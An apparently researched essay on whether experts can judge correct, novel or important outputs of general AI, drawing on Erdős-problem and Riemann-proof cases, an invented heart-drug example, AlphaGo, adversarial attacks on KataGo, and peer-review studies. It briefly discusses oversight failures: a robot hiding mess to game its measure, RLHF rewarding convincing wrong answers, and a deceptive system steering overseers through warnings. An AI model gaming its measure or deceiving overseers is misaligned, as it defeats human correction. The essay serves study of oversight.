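# Whether human experts can recognise and evaluate important outputs from highly capable general AI

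## What must an expert judge about an AI's output?

Specialists routinely judge other people's work. A referee reviews a journal paper or a pharmacologist reviews a proposed drug trial, and usually the reviewer could have produced something similar with enough time. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce proofs, hypotheses and designs that their reviewers could not have produced even with enough time. A correct and important output may draw on more fields, or run to more pages, than any one specialist can follow. Whether experts can recognise and evaluate such outputs is now a central question in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems reliable and under human control.

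How hard an output is to judge depends on the kind of system. Narrow AI handles one kind of task and gives its output in a fixed form. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of research, describes its knowledge as correspondingly limited. For example, every output of the Go-playing program AlphaGo is a move on a Go board. General AI works across many fields and kinds of task, and it can combine them in one output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for much the same thing and describes its abilities as still "jagged", meaning that a system can excel at a hard task and fail at an easier one.

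The boundary between narrow and general AI is blurry. A widely used scheme by Morris and colleagues sorts systems into these two categories, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that generality comes in degrees. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), sets out five levels, the highest of which covers every human cognitive task. For someone evaluating an output, though, the output's form matters more than the number of tasks the system can do. A Go move always goes to the same kind of expert and faces the same test, but it isn't obvious who should evaluate an argument that starts in cardiology and ends in eye medicine.

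A significant output is one that, if correct, should change what specialists believe or what people do. Ground truth is an answer that doesn't depend on the evaluator's opinion, such as the result of an experiment or of a finished game. AlphaGo's games provide it within hours, but a clinical trial may take years and may still resolve only part of the expert's question.

### Four judgements

An expert must judge whether an AI's output is correct, whether it is new, whether it matters and what it means. These are separate questions, but they are easy to conflate because one person often settles all four in a single reading in ordinary scientific work. Mathematics shows how easily an expert can settle one without settling the others, since correctness is easier to establish there than in almost any other field.

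In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, which are among the hundreds of open questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he personally knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The announcement was wrong about the solutions' novelty, and this could be shown without finding a flaw in the mathematics.

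*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes a project that ran an AI system on 700 conjectures from Bloom's list and had human experts assess its output. The project counted 13 problems as addressed, of which eight already had solutions in the literature and five had solutions that seemed to be new.

Experts can't be certain that a result is new, because a search can find an earlier solution but can't prove that none exists. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an AI system's proof that was checked in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that software can verify every step. A forum member with a good record of finding forgotten solutions looked for an earlier one and found none, but the write-up says one may still turn up. Experts must also judge whether a proof answers the intended question, since a correct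 proof can answer a slightly different one. An earlier proof had settled one version of this problem, but it was unclear whether that was the intended version.

An expert must also judge whether a result matters. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, calls Problem #728 open but minor, and says that it was solved with known methods. He also discusses the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps, to which a mathematician working with an AI found a counterexample in July 2026. The counterexample works in three or more dimensions, but experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. An outsider who knew only the conjecture's name would have misjudged how much had changed. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) treats recognising which questions matter and which ideas are new as the core of research, and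 producing formal arguments as secondary.

To judge what a result means, an expert must understand what it shows, how it works and what follows from it. The Hindustan Times observed in November 2026 that, for most of the history of mathematics, convincing people that a result was true also meant explaining why, because only someone who followed a proof could check it. Software such as Lean can check a proof itself, so people can be convinced that a result is true without understanding why.

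### A heart drug for the eye

An invented case shows the four judgements at work outside mathematics. None of the pharmacology is real.

Doctors have prescribed compound K for decades to steady an irregular heartbeat. A general AI, searching for new uses of old drugs, proposes that K would slow an inherited disease in which the light-sensing cells of the retina die. It argues that K partly blocks a channel through which sodium enters heart muscle cells, and that the light-sensing cells have a closely related channel. In patients with the disease, this related channel stays open too long and the excess sodium kills the cells. It concludes that half the usual heart dose of K should keep these cells alive.

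An expert must judge whether the output is correct. A heart specialist can vouch for what K does to the channel, and a retina specialist for how the cells die. But the argument also depends on whether K, taken as a tablet, gets from the blood into the retina in a useful amount. That question falls between their fields, and neither would normally ask it. Suppose each specialist is 90% confident in their own part, and the step from blood to retina deserves only 50% confidence. If the three are independent, the probability that the whole argument holds is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 40%. A committee told by each specialist that their own part looks fine could easily estimate a probability nearer 90%.

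Judging the argument also doesn't settle whether the conclusion is true. K might fail in patients even if nearly every step of the argument was sound, or it might help them for a reason the AI never mentioned. Only a trial can show whether K helps patients, and someone has to decide that the proposal deserves one.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes how Google's AI system Co-Scientist suggested new uses for approved drugs. After encouraging feedback from clinical experts, researchers picked five candidates and tested them in the laboratory against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, as a quick check before any more expensive study. The paper also says that large-scale experimental validation is infeasible, so for many proposals an expert's opinion decides whether they are ever tested. *When AI Does Science* (2025), an independent test of another such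 system, KOSMOS, in radiation biology, warns that fluent writing can look like careful reasoning and so mislead an expert. The study therefore treated three of the system's hypotheses as unproven claims and tested each against data.

To judge whether K's effect on the eye is new, the experts have to search two literatures that use different words. A cardiologist may have noted in a 1985 case report, which no eye doctor ever read, that a few patients on K kept their sight unusually long.

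Whether the idea matters depends on facts that the argument about sodium leaves out: how many people have the disease, what else helps them, and how risky it is to give a heart drug to someone with a healthy heart. Delaying blindness by ten years would change medical practice, but delaying it by two months probably wouldn't. Patients and the people who treat them are best placed to judge this, though they may know little about sodium channels.

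An expert must judge what a result means. Suppose the trial goes ahead and patients on K do keep their sight longer. K also lowers blood pressure, and that could be what protected the cells, even though the result would seem to confirm the AI's claim about the channel. If so, a company that now develops a stronger channel blocker with no effect on blood pressure will spend years on a drug that can't work, even if the trial itself was sound.

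### Three errors

Experts can fail in three ways. Dismissal is rejecting or neglecting an output that is correct and significant. False acceptance is accepting an output that is wrong. Misreading is accepting a correct output but being wrong about what it shows, how it works, whether it is new or what follows from it.

| Error | The output is in fact | What the expert does | Judgement that fails |
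|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | correct and significant | rejects or ignores it | correctness, novelty or importance |
| False acceptance | wrong | accepts it | correctness |
| Misreading | correct | accepts it and draws a wrong conclusion from it | novelty or meaning |

The retina specialist commits a dismissal if compound K works and he closes the file because the first half of the argument is about hearts. He might think the claim is false, or assume that someone must have tried it already. The committee commits a false acceptance if it endorses K and K never reaches the retina. The company with its channel blocker misread a true result, as did Weil when he mistook old solutions for new ones.

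When an expert accepts a false claim, the error tends to come to light eventually, because people act on the claim and the trial fails. A claim that is wrongly dismissed never gets a trial, so the expert sees no evidence of the mistake. Counts of expert errors will therefore tend to miss wrongful dismissals unless researchers go back and test the claims that experts rejected. Misreadings can also last a long time, because a successful trial seems to confirm the wrong explanation.

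General caution does not fix all three errors. A specialist who demands stronger evidence before accepting any output will accept fewer wrong outputs but dismiss more correct ones. To reduce both errors at once, he has to get better at telling good outputs from bad. A higher bar for acceptance may not reduce misreading at all, because misreading begins after an output is accepted.

### Where the question came from

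"Catching crumbs from the table" (Chiang, 2000), a one-page story in *Nature*, imagines an extreme version of this problem. Herche and Kern (2025), in *Scientists and Their Discoveries*, describe its form as an editorial for a science journal of a distant future. No one has submitted original research to the journal for 25 years. "Metahumans", people whose minds were altered by gene therapy before birth, do all the new science and share it through a direct neural link that ordinary brains can't use. The remaining human scientists interpret this work, a practice the editorial calls hermeneutics. Some decipher rough translations of metahuman papers, and others take metahuman devices apart to learn the principles behind them.

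The human scientists in Chiang's editorial struggle to understand what metahuman science means. They rarely need to ask whether it is correct, because the metahumans' devices work, and they can test their own interpretations by experiment. They can also help judge its importance, since they may notice applications that metahumans overlook because metahumans don't share human concerns. Experts who evaluate today's AI have a harder task in one respect, because they can't assume that its output is correct.

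Technical work on this question began with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which gave the name "scalable oversight" to the problem of training a system towards a goal that is impractical to check often. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a stray phone. The best test would be whether the user was happy with the work after inspecting it closely for a few hours. The user is competent to judge the work but can't spend those hours on every training run. Designers therefore rely on signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt, and the robot can do well on this measure by hiding the mess.

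Later researchers widened the term "scalable oversight". *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both the cost of frequent evaluation and the separate difficulty that some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate well. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. They credit the 2016 paper, but the problem has changed. More time would solve it for the owner of the cleaning robot, but might not for the retina specialist, who could read the cardiology for a month and still not think to ask about the crossing from the blood.

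### Why it matters for safety

People who can't judge a system's outputs can't reliably correct the system. Developers often train a general AI by having people rate its answers and then training it to give answers that earn high ratings. If the raters approve of answers that are wrong but convincing, the training rewards those answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes this as a fundamental limitation of the method because people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and plenty of time.

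Experts can't make good use of an AI's warnings if they can't evaluate them. Suppose an AI reports a flaw in a dam's design, or reports that another AI has tampered with a safety test, and no engineer on site can follow its argument. If the engineers ignore a true warning, they lose the benefit of having a more capable system, but if they act on every such warning, a faulty or deceptive system can steer their decisions. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the same difficulty when it asks what an overseer should do about a system that appears to be misbehaving but may be doing something sensible that the overseer doesn't understand. Trusting or distrusting every output wouldn't achieve what Bowman and colleagues describe as the aim of the whole field, which is to get trustworthy information out of untrustworthy models.

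In 2022 the same researchers wrote that no system yet broadly exceeded human abilities, so experiments had to imitate the problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model, about half of them unverified at the time, according to Liu. Mathematicians then had to work out which were correct, which were new and which mattered. A month later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The Hindustan Times reported that he did not yet fully understand the proof himself.

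## Why does judgement formed on narrow AI carry over badly to general AI?

Most experts who now review AI-written proofs and drug proposals formed their idea of AI from simpler systems, such as chess engines, programs that read X-rays or last year's chatbots. They bring to this work a sense of when a machine is likely to be right, which may be very useful or useless depending on how they developed it.

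*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan and needed no other. Daniel Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he stayed confident in his assessments even after the training school's results showed that they predicted almost nothing. The two psychologists expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

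They describe intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back a stored pattern, which supplies the answer. Chess masters can spot a good move at a glance because they have stored an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back, although at first they couldn't say how they knew.

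This kind of skill develops only when the same cues reliably go with the same outcomes and people can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building usually gives signs before it collapses, so fire commanders can learn to read them. Nobody can learn to pick stocks that way, because any public sign that a share was about to rise would already have raised its price. Confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. It often depends on how well the available information fits together, so people without the skill can feel as sure as people with it.

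People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but his hunches kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands and was infecting the patients himself.

### What a Go program teaches its evaluators

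People who evaluate a Go program have almost ideal conditions for learning to judge it. Nearly every output is a stone on one of the board's 361 points, so each new move resembles thousands that an expert has seen before. The rules never change, so the signs of danger stay the same from year to year. Winning is the only measure of success, and the result arrives within hours. An expert can judge a move and see what came of it hundreds of times a year.

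The best-known case of experts meeting an AI output they didn't understand went through all these steps in an afternoon. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone in a largely open area on the right-hand side of the board. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo and then advised its makers, found the move odd at first. Then he saw how the stone worked with the others. "It's not a human move," he said, repeatedly calling it beautiful, according to a Wired passage quoted in The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google’s AI play Go* (2016). Lee left the table while his clock ran, according to *Our creative, beautiful, unpredictable machines*, a blog post from the time of the match. The American commentator Michael Redmond called the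 move creative.

DeepMind trained one part of AlphaGo on records of human games to estimate how likely a human was to choose each possible move. Google gave the figure for move 37 as 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway because it had learned from millions of games against itself to estimate separately which moves lead to wins, and by that estimate the move was good. The experts' surprise therefore correctly reflected how unlikely a human was to play the move, but it was not evidence about whether the move would work.

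AlphaGo won the game and took the match by four games to one (Google, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, 2016). The win didn't prove that move 37 was responsible. An AlphaGo researcher told the University of Toronto that it is generally hard in Go to decide which moves are decisive. He was discussing the fourth game, which Lee won with the help of a move that AlphaGo had also rated at 1 in 10,000. But players could try move 37 in their own games or test it against other programs, and every attempt ended in a result.

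### A weakness that years of use did not reveal

Even these conditions left a large gap in what experts knew. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human, as a playing partner and analyst since 2019. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting.

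The attacker beat KataGo without playing good Go, and human amateurs could beat the attacker. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it all, a danger that a human would have noticed. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, he then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since repeated the trick against several leading programs.

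Nobody is known to have exploited the weakness before, although KataGo's users had received quick, clear feedback from thousands of games. Nearly all of that feedback came from ordinary positions. The users had learned, correctly, that KataGo handled those positions better than they did, but nothing had prompted them to ask where this stopped being true. The attacker found the weakness because it was searching for one. People who use general AI encounter unusual situations far more often than Go players do, because a request can combine subjects in a way nobody has tried before.

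### What is missing with general AI

Suppose the heart specialist reviewing the proposal about compound K, the invented heart drug for the eye, has worked for ten years with a program that reads heart scans. She has become skilled at spotting its mistakes, which cluster in blurred images, because a second scan or an operation soon showed whether she or the program was right. But the proposal about K has no equivalent of a blurred image, and she has no earlier proposals from which to learn what the warning signs would be.

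Because general AI has jagged abilities, one impressive result is also less reason to trust the next than it would be with a person. A colleague who can do the hardest work in a field can usually do the easier work too. After the Riemann proof of November 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI raised the possibility that AI models might solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

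There is also no single score, because the reviewer has four separate judgements to make. If she hears that a trial "failed", she may not learn which judgement was wrong. The drug might never have reached the retina, or it might have reached it and had no effect.

Feedback is also slow, and most of it never comes. Imagine a reviewer who reads 100 proposals a year, sends the best 10 for testing and waits three years for each result. After four years he has judged 400 proposals and knows the outcome of about 10, all of which he had picked himself. His choices help produce the evidence that seems to support his judgement, because the proposals he rejects are never tested.

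How well people can learn to judge an AI's outputs depends more on the task than on whether the system is narrow or general. When a general AI writes a computer program, a programmer can run it and see within minutes whether it works. It is harder to learn to judge a narrow system that predicts which borrowers will default, because defaults are rare and Kahneman and Klein class the task as one with weak cues. General AI makes the problem worse because people can move from a task with quick feedback to one with almost none while using the same system, which answers in the same manner.

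Kahneman and Klein call the resulting pattern "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, can be skilled with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much less skilled at noticing signs of fraud. Both professionals and observers find it hard to tell where the skill ends. Financial analysts get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, which can make them overconfident about the long term, where feedback is sparse. Similarly, ten good years with a scan-reading program could make the heart specialist confident that she can judge AI in general, when she is skilled only at judging AI that reads scans.

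### Measuring a system against a human

Experts with no useful experience of a new system may judge it by the mind they know best, the human mind. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) argue that even people with advanced technical training automatically attribute human traits to technology. They examine how this affects research into large language models (LLMs), the programs trained on text that underlie most general AI. They question the assumption, among others, that researchers should test these models on benchmarks made for people.

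*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes the opposite error. Anthropocentric bias means holding a system to human standards without justification, and refusing to count an ability as real if it differs from the human version. The paper's argument depends on distinguishing performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from competence, which is what it could do under ideal conditions. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or have competence and still fail because they panic in the exam. Psychologists allow for both possibilities when they study people, but Millière and Rathkopf say that LLM researchers almost always worry about success without competence and rarely about failure despite competence.

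They call the resulting mistake "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a system's failure at a task always means it lacks the ability being tested. They distinguish three other possible causes of failure.

A test may demand a skill besides the one it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank tested models' sensitivity to grammar in two ways. They asked a model outright whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence, and they compared the probabilities it assigned to the two. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, so the direct question had partly tested the ability to talk about grammar. Lakretz and colleagues found that people outperformed models on sentences with deeply nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt,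 the models did as well as people or better.

A system may also have too little computation to work with. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can process a problem for a variable number of steps before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big when it ran for few steps, and "glow sticks", the correct answer, when it ran for more.

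Finally, one process inside a system can interfere with another. Nanda and colleagues studied a small network learning a form of arithmetic. The network had already developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept spoiling its results until further training removed them.

An enthusiast could abuse this argument by finding an excuse for every failure. To prevent that, Millière and Rathkopf require that the extra demand makes performance worse and is separate from the ability in question. This test doesn't settle every case. Webb and colleagues found that LLMs could match people at puzzles such as seeing how one string of letters was changed and changing another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled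 version requires counting, which LLMs do badly without a tool. The two groups disagree about whether counting is a separate skill or part of the reasoning.

The other bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe, "mechanistic chauvinism", applies when a system succeeds. It is the assumption that a system lacks a real ability if its method differs from the human one. They grant that a system which looked up sums in a giant table would not be competent at addition, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. But a system with a general method for adding would be competent even if no human added that way. One argument for judging LLMs by a human yardstick is that human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and that LLMs learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf accept the yardstick as a starting point, but not as a condition that every system must meet.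 They also warn against overcorrecting and seeing human abilities where there are none.

Millière and Rathkopf write about the abilities of AI systems. An output can be correct whatever the abilities of the system that produced it, but an expert's view of those abilities can affect whether she reads the output at all. A mathematician who once saw a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may decide not to read an AI's proof, even if she has no general distrust of new ideas. The counting mistake is weak evidence about whether the proof is correct.

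### When experience goes out of date

Accurate knowledge of an AI system can become outdated. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to include positions from the ring attack in 0.08% of KataGo's training games. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 of its games against a new version at a low search setting, so the belief that KataGo couldn't handle rings was now mostly wrong. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the same version, even though KataGo now searched much further ahead. This showed that the developers hadn't fixed the problem.

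KataGo plays one game, and its developers publish its successive versions. A general AI can change in many more ways at once. Its developers replace the underlying model, connect it to new tools or let it work longer on each answer. The glow stick example shows that more computation alone can turn a wrong answer into a right one. An expert who found a system useless at chemistry in spring may have been right then, but that judgement may since have become outdated.

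Expert forecasts can lag far behind AI progress. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that AlphaGo's victory came a decade before many experts had thought possible. He has an interest in saying so, but there is a more recent example in the Riemann Hypothesis. Not long before Levent Alpöge announced his computer-checked proof on 20 November 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, had told the Forecasting Research Institute there was a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous set that includes the Riemann Hypothesis, by the end of the year. Prediction markets also gave low odds of the hypothesis being proved or disproved.

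These misses are weaker evidence than they seem. Tao was speculating, and events with a 10% probability happen one time in ten. Someone who had thought 10% and 50% equally likely to be the right figure should now consider 50% five times as likely as 10%. That is a large shift, but it rests on one event, and people remember the forecasts that failed most dramatically. The superforecasters may also have underestimated human mathematicians. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft of a rival proof, written without AI, with colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement, though mathematicians were still working through it.

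Forecasting is also a different skill from judging finished work. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Tao could be wrong by decades about when a proof will arrive and still be an excellent judge of the proof. But the forecast can influence the judgement. A specialist who thinks AI is 20 years away from a result has a reason to assume a mistake when the result turns up now, and may read only until they find something suspicious.

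### Experts can ask questions, and they can learn

One great advantage of evaluating general AI rather than AlphaGo is that experts can question it. Fan Hui could only look at the board and work out for himself what move 37 was for. The retina specialist can ask how K would get from the blood into the eye, what would show that the idea is wrong, and why half the usual dose should be enough. Asking questions helps because people can often follow an insight that they couldn't have had themselves. Kahneman and Klein note that the chess champions Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters missed, but that weaker players could recognise that the champions were right when led through those patterns.

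Experts can learn even from a system that explains nothing. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. They searched the program's internal representations for patterns that seemed to guide its plans. They kept a pattern only if another AI could learn it and it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. Then they chose positions that illustrated each pattern and turned them into puzzles.

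Four leading grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles. They first tried to solve a set unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and then tried a new set based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new set than on the first.

| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Correct before | Correct after |
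|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, while the grandmaster preferred a natural developing move. After seeing the calculations, he called AlphaZero's choice "clever" because the pawn's advance left a weakness that White could use later. AlphaZero was never taught human rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early. Schut and colleagues suggest that these rules narrow the ideas that human players consider.

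Each player solved only 12 or 16 puzzles per round, so the fourth grandmaster's gain amounts to a single puzzle. The researchers describe no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's calculations, so part of the improvement could have come from easier puzzles in the last round. The players also didn't learn every idea. One chose AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but afterwards rejected its move in a new puzzle on the same theme. Others mentioned the right move in their notes and then played something else, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more.

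Schut and colleagues suggest that players might understand more if they could try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. A general AI already allows that kind of exchange in words. But the grandmasters could find out at once whether they had understood, because their puzzles came with answers from a program that plays chess far better than any human. The retina specialist has no such answers. When she asks how K reaches the retina, the reply comes from the same system whose proposal she is trying to check, and it may be as wrong and as well written as the proposal.

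Experts may still notice when a case fits no familiar pattern, a useful habit from their earlier experience. Kahneman and Klein count this ability as a mark of real expertise. When a patient's symptoms don't fit together, good diagnosticians stop relying on their first impression and begin a deliberate search. Engineers and weather forecasters, who get clear feedback and suffer direct consequences for their errors, typically refuse to judge matters outside their field. A retina specialist with that habit would notice that she has no intuition about whether K crosses from the blood into the eye, and would ask a pharmacologist to measure it.

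## When do experts dismiss an output that matters?

A reviewer will ask a pharmacologist to measure compound K in the eye only if the reviewer thinks the proposal is worth testing. Much scientific work is rejected at this stage. According to the University of Vermont, editors at the journal *Science* reject about 80% of submissions before any outside specialist reads them. Journals and grant committees have long made such decisions about human work, and several studies have tried to find out how often they reject important work.

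### Novel research proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on diseases of the hormone system. The team recruited 142 accomplished scientists from the school, some of whom had never worked on these diseases, and gave each 15 randomly chosen proposals. The scientists rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or what the other reviewers thought.

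To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords. The team then calculated what share of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of life-science papers. A proposal to treat an eye disease with a heart drug would count as novel if nobody had connected the two before.

More novel proposals generally got lower scores, although a little novelty raised a proposal's score and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. A straight-line estimate, which doesn't capture this pattern, put the most novel proposal about 2.7 points below the least novel, after allowing for such things as topic, length and the author's publication record.

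Boudreau and colleagues think experts misjudge novel proposals because they interpret them using knowledge that doesn't apply. An earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), found that doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of the penalty for novelty. Reviewers also disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones. If they had been guessing, their scores for novel proposals should have varied more. Averaging more scores would reduce that kind of error, but it can't remove an error that most reviewers share.

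However, the low scores may have been partly deserved, because very novel ideas may be worse on average. The team could assign reviewers at random but not novelty, and nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded. The estimate also comes from only 689 of the 2,130 scores, because the team had detailed records only for authors at the school.

The experiment gives firmer evidence about a reviewer's own field, because it assigned reviewers to proposals at random. Reviewers whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those furthest away. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that close experts notice more flaws, and they found signs that these experts were better at telling the strongest proposals apart. A heart specialist might therefore give K a low score because she knows more than the other reviewers about the sodium argument or because she knows less about the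 leap to the eye, and the score alone wouldn't show which.

### What happened to rejected papers

Scientists often abandon a rejected proposal, but they often publish a rejected paper in another journal, so researchers can count its citations. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, of which 808 were eventually published somewhere. The three journals had rejected the 14 most cited of these, 12 of them without outside review.

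These rejections are weaker evidence against the journals than they seem, because the journals rejected nearly everything. *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?*, a critical blog post by Statsguy, points out that they accepted only 6.2% of submissions. If they had picked papers at random, they would still have had about a 40% chance of rejecting all 14. It would be fairer to count only manuscripts that were eventually published, as all 14 were. The journals accepted 62 of these, or 7.7%, which lowers the chance to about 33%.

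If the journals had chosen at random, they would have accepted about one of the 14 most-cited papers. They accepted none, but that difference is far too small to show a bias against outstanding work. It is still a poor result for editors who generally did better than chance. Siler and colleagues found that manuscripts with higher reviewer scores tended to receive more citations later, and that among rejected manuscripts, those that editors turned down without review received fewer citations than those sent to reviewers.

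Citations are also a crude measure of importance. Scientists may cite a paper often because it describes a useful method, and an editor may reject an excellent study because it doesn't suit the journal's readers. All 14 papers appeared in other peer-reviewed journals, so the rejections only delayed their publication.

Other evidence suggests that rejection usually does predict fewer citations. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that rejected manuscripts received only about 40% as many citations as the typical paper in the journal that eventually published them. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, describes a study of economics journals by Card and DellaVigna, which found that even among rejected papers, those that reviewers had liked better went on to receive more citations. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found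 that papers rejected by one social simulation journal and later published elsewhere received about 14 citations on average, against about 34 for the papers the journal published itself.

### Recognition that comes late

Scientists can also overlook a paper after it is published. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tracked citations to more than a million papers published in 2001 for 14 years. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs of journals from distant fields. They called papers with scores in the top 1% of their field highly novel. Only 11% of papers made any new combination.

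Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of becoming a "big hit", meaning one of the 1% most cited papers in their field and year. They were less likely than other papers to be among the most cited in their first three years, but more likely from the fourth year onwards. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show a clear advantage. The recognition came mainly from other fields, and novel papers were not necessarily more likely to become highly cited in their own.

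Highly novel papers have 40% higher odds of becoming big hits, but big hits are still rare among them. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of becoming one, a highly novel paper has a chance of about 1.4%. A reader who ignored every highly novel paper would be right about nearly all of them, at least by this measure, but would miss a disproportionate share of the important papers.

Novel papers also appeared in less prominent journals than comparable papers did, but this may not be because the best journals had turned them away. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, and also measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in the references. They found that more novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even when reviewers had been equally enthusiastic about them.

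These results may differ because a finished paper contains evidence, while reviewers have to take the idea in a grant proposal on trust. Researchers may also send unusual papers to less prominent journals without first being rejected elsewhere. The studies don't show which explanation is right, but together they don't support the idea that experts dislike novelty in general. Boudreau's reviewers, for example, rewarded small amounts of it. If the pattern carries over to AI, experts are more likely to dismiss an untested proposal that joins two distant fields than one with laboratory results.

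### When the reviewer knows that an AI did the work

Boudreau's reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals, but people who review an AI's output often know that an AI produced it, and this could lower their opinion of it. An experiment can isolate this effect by showing the same proof to two groups of mathematicians, telling only one group that an AI wrote it, and comparing their ratings.

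An expert who rates an output lower because an AI produced it isn't necessarily making a mistake. Suppose AI-written proofs in some field have been wrong much more often than human ones. A mathematician with only an hour can't check a long proof completely, so it makes sense for her to use what she knows about its source. It would be a mistake if she had checked every step and still trusted the proof less, or if she thought a correct theorem was less important because an AI had found it.

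The label may matter more now because the writing is a less reliable guide to quality. Terence Tao said in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that terrible mathematicians also used to write terribly, emphasising the wrong things, but that AI "has broken that signal". Readers could once give up on a bad proof after a page, but a bad proof may now read well, so they have to spend longer on it or rely on the label.

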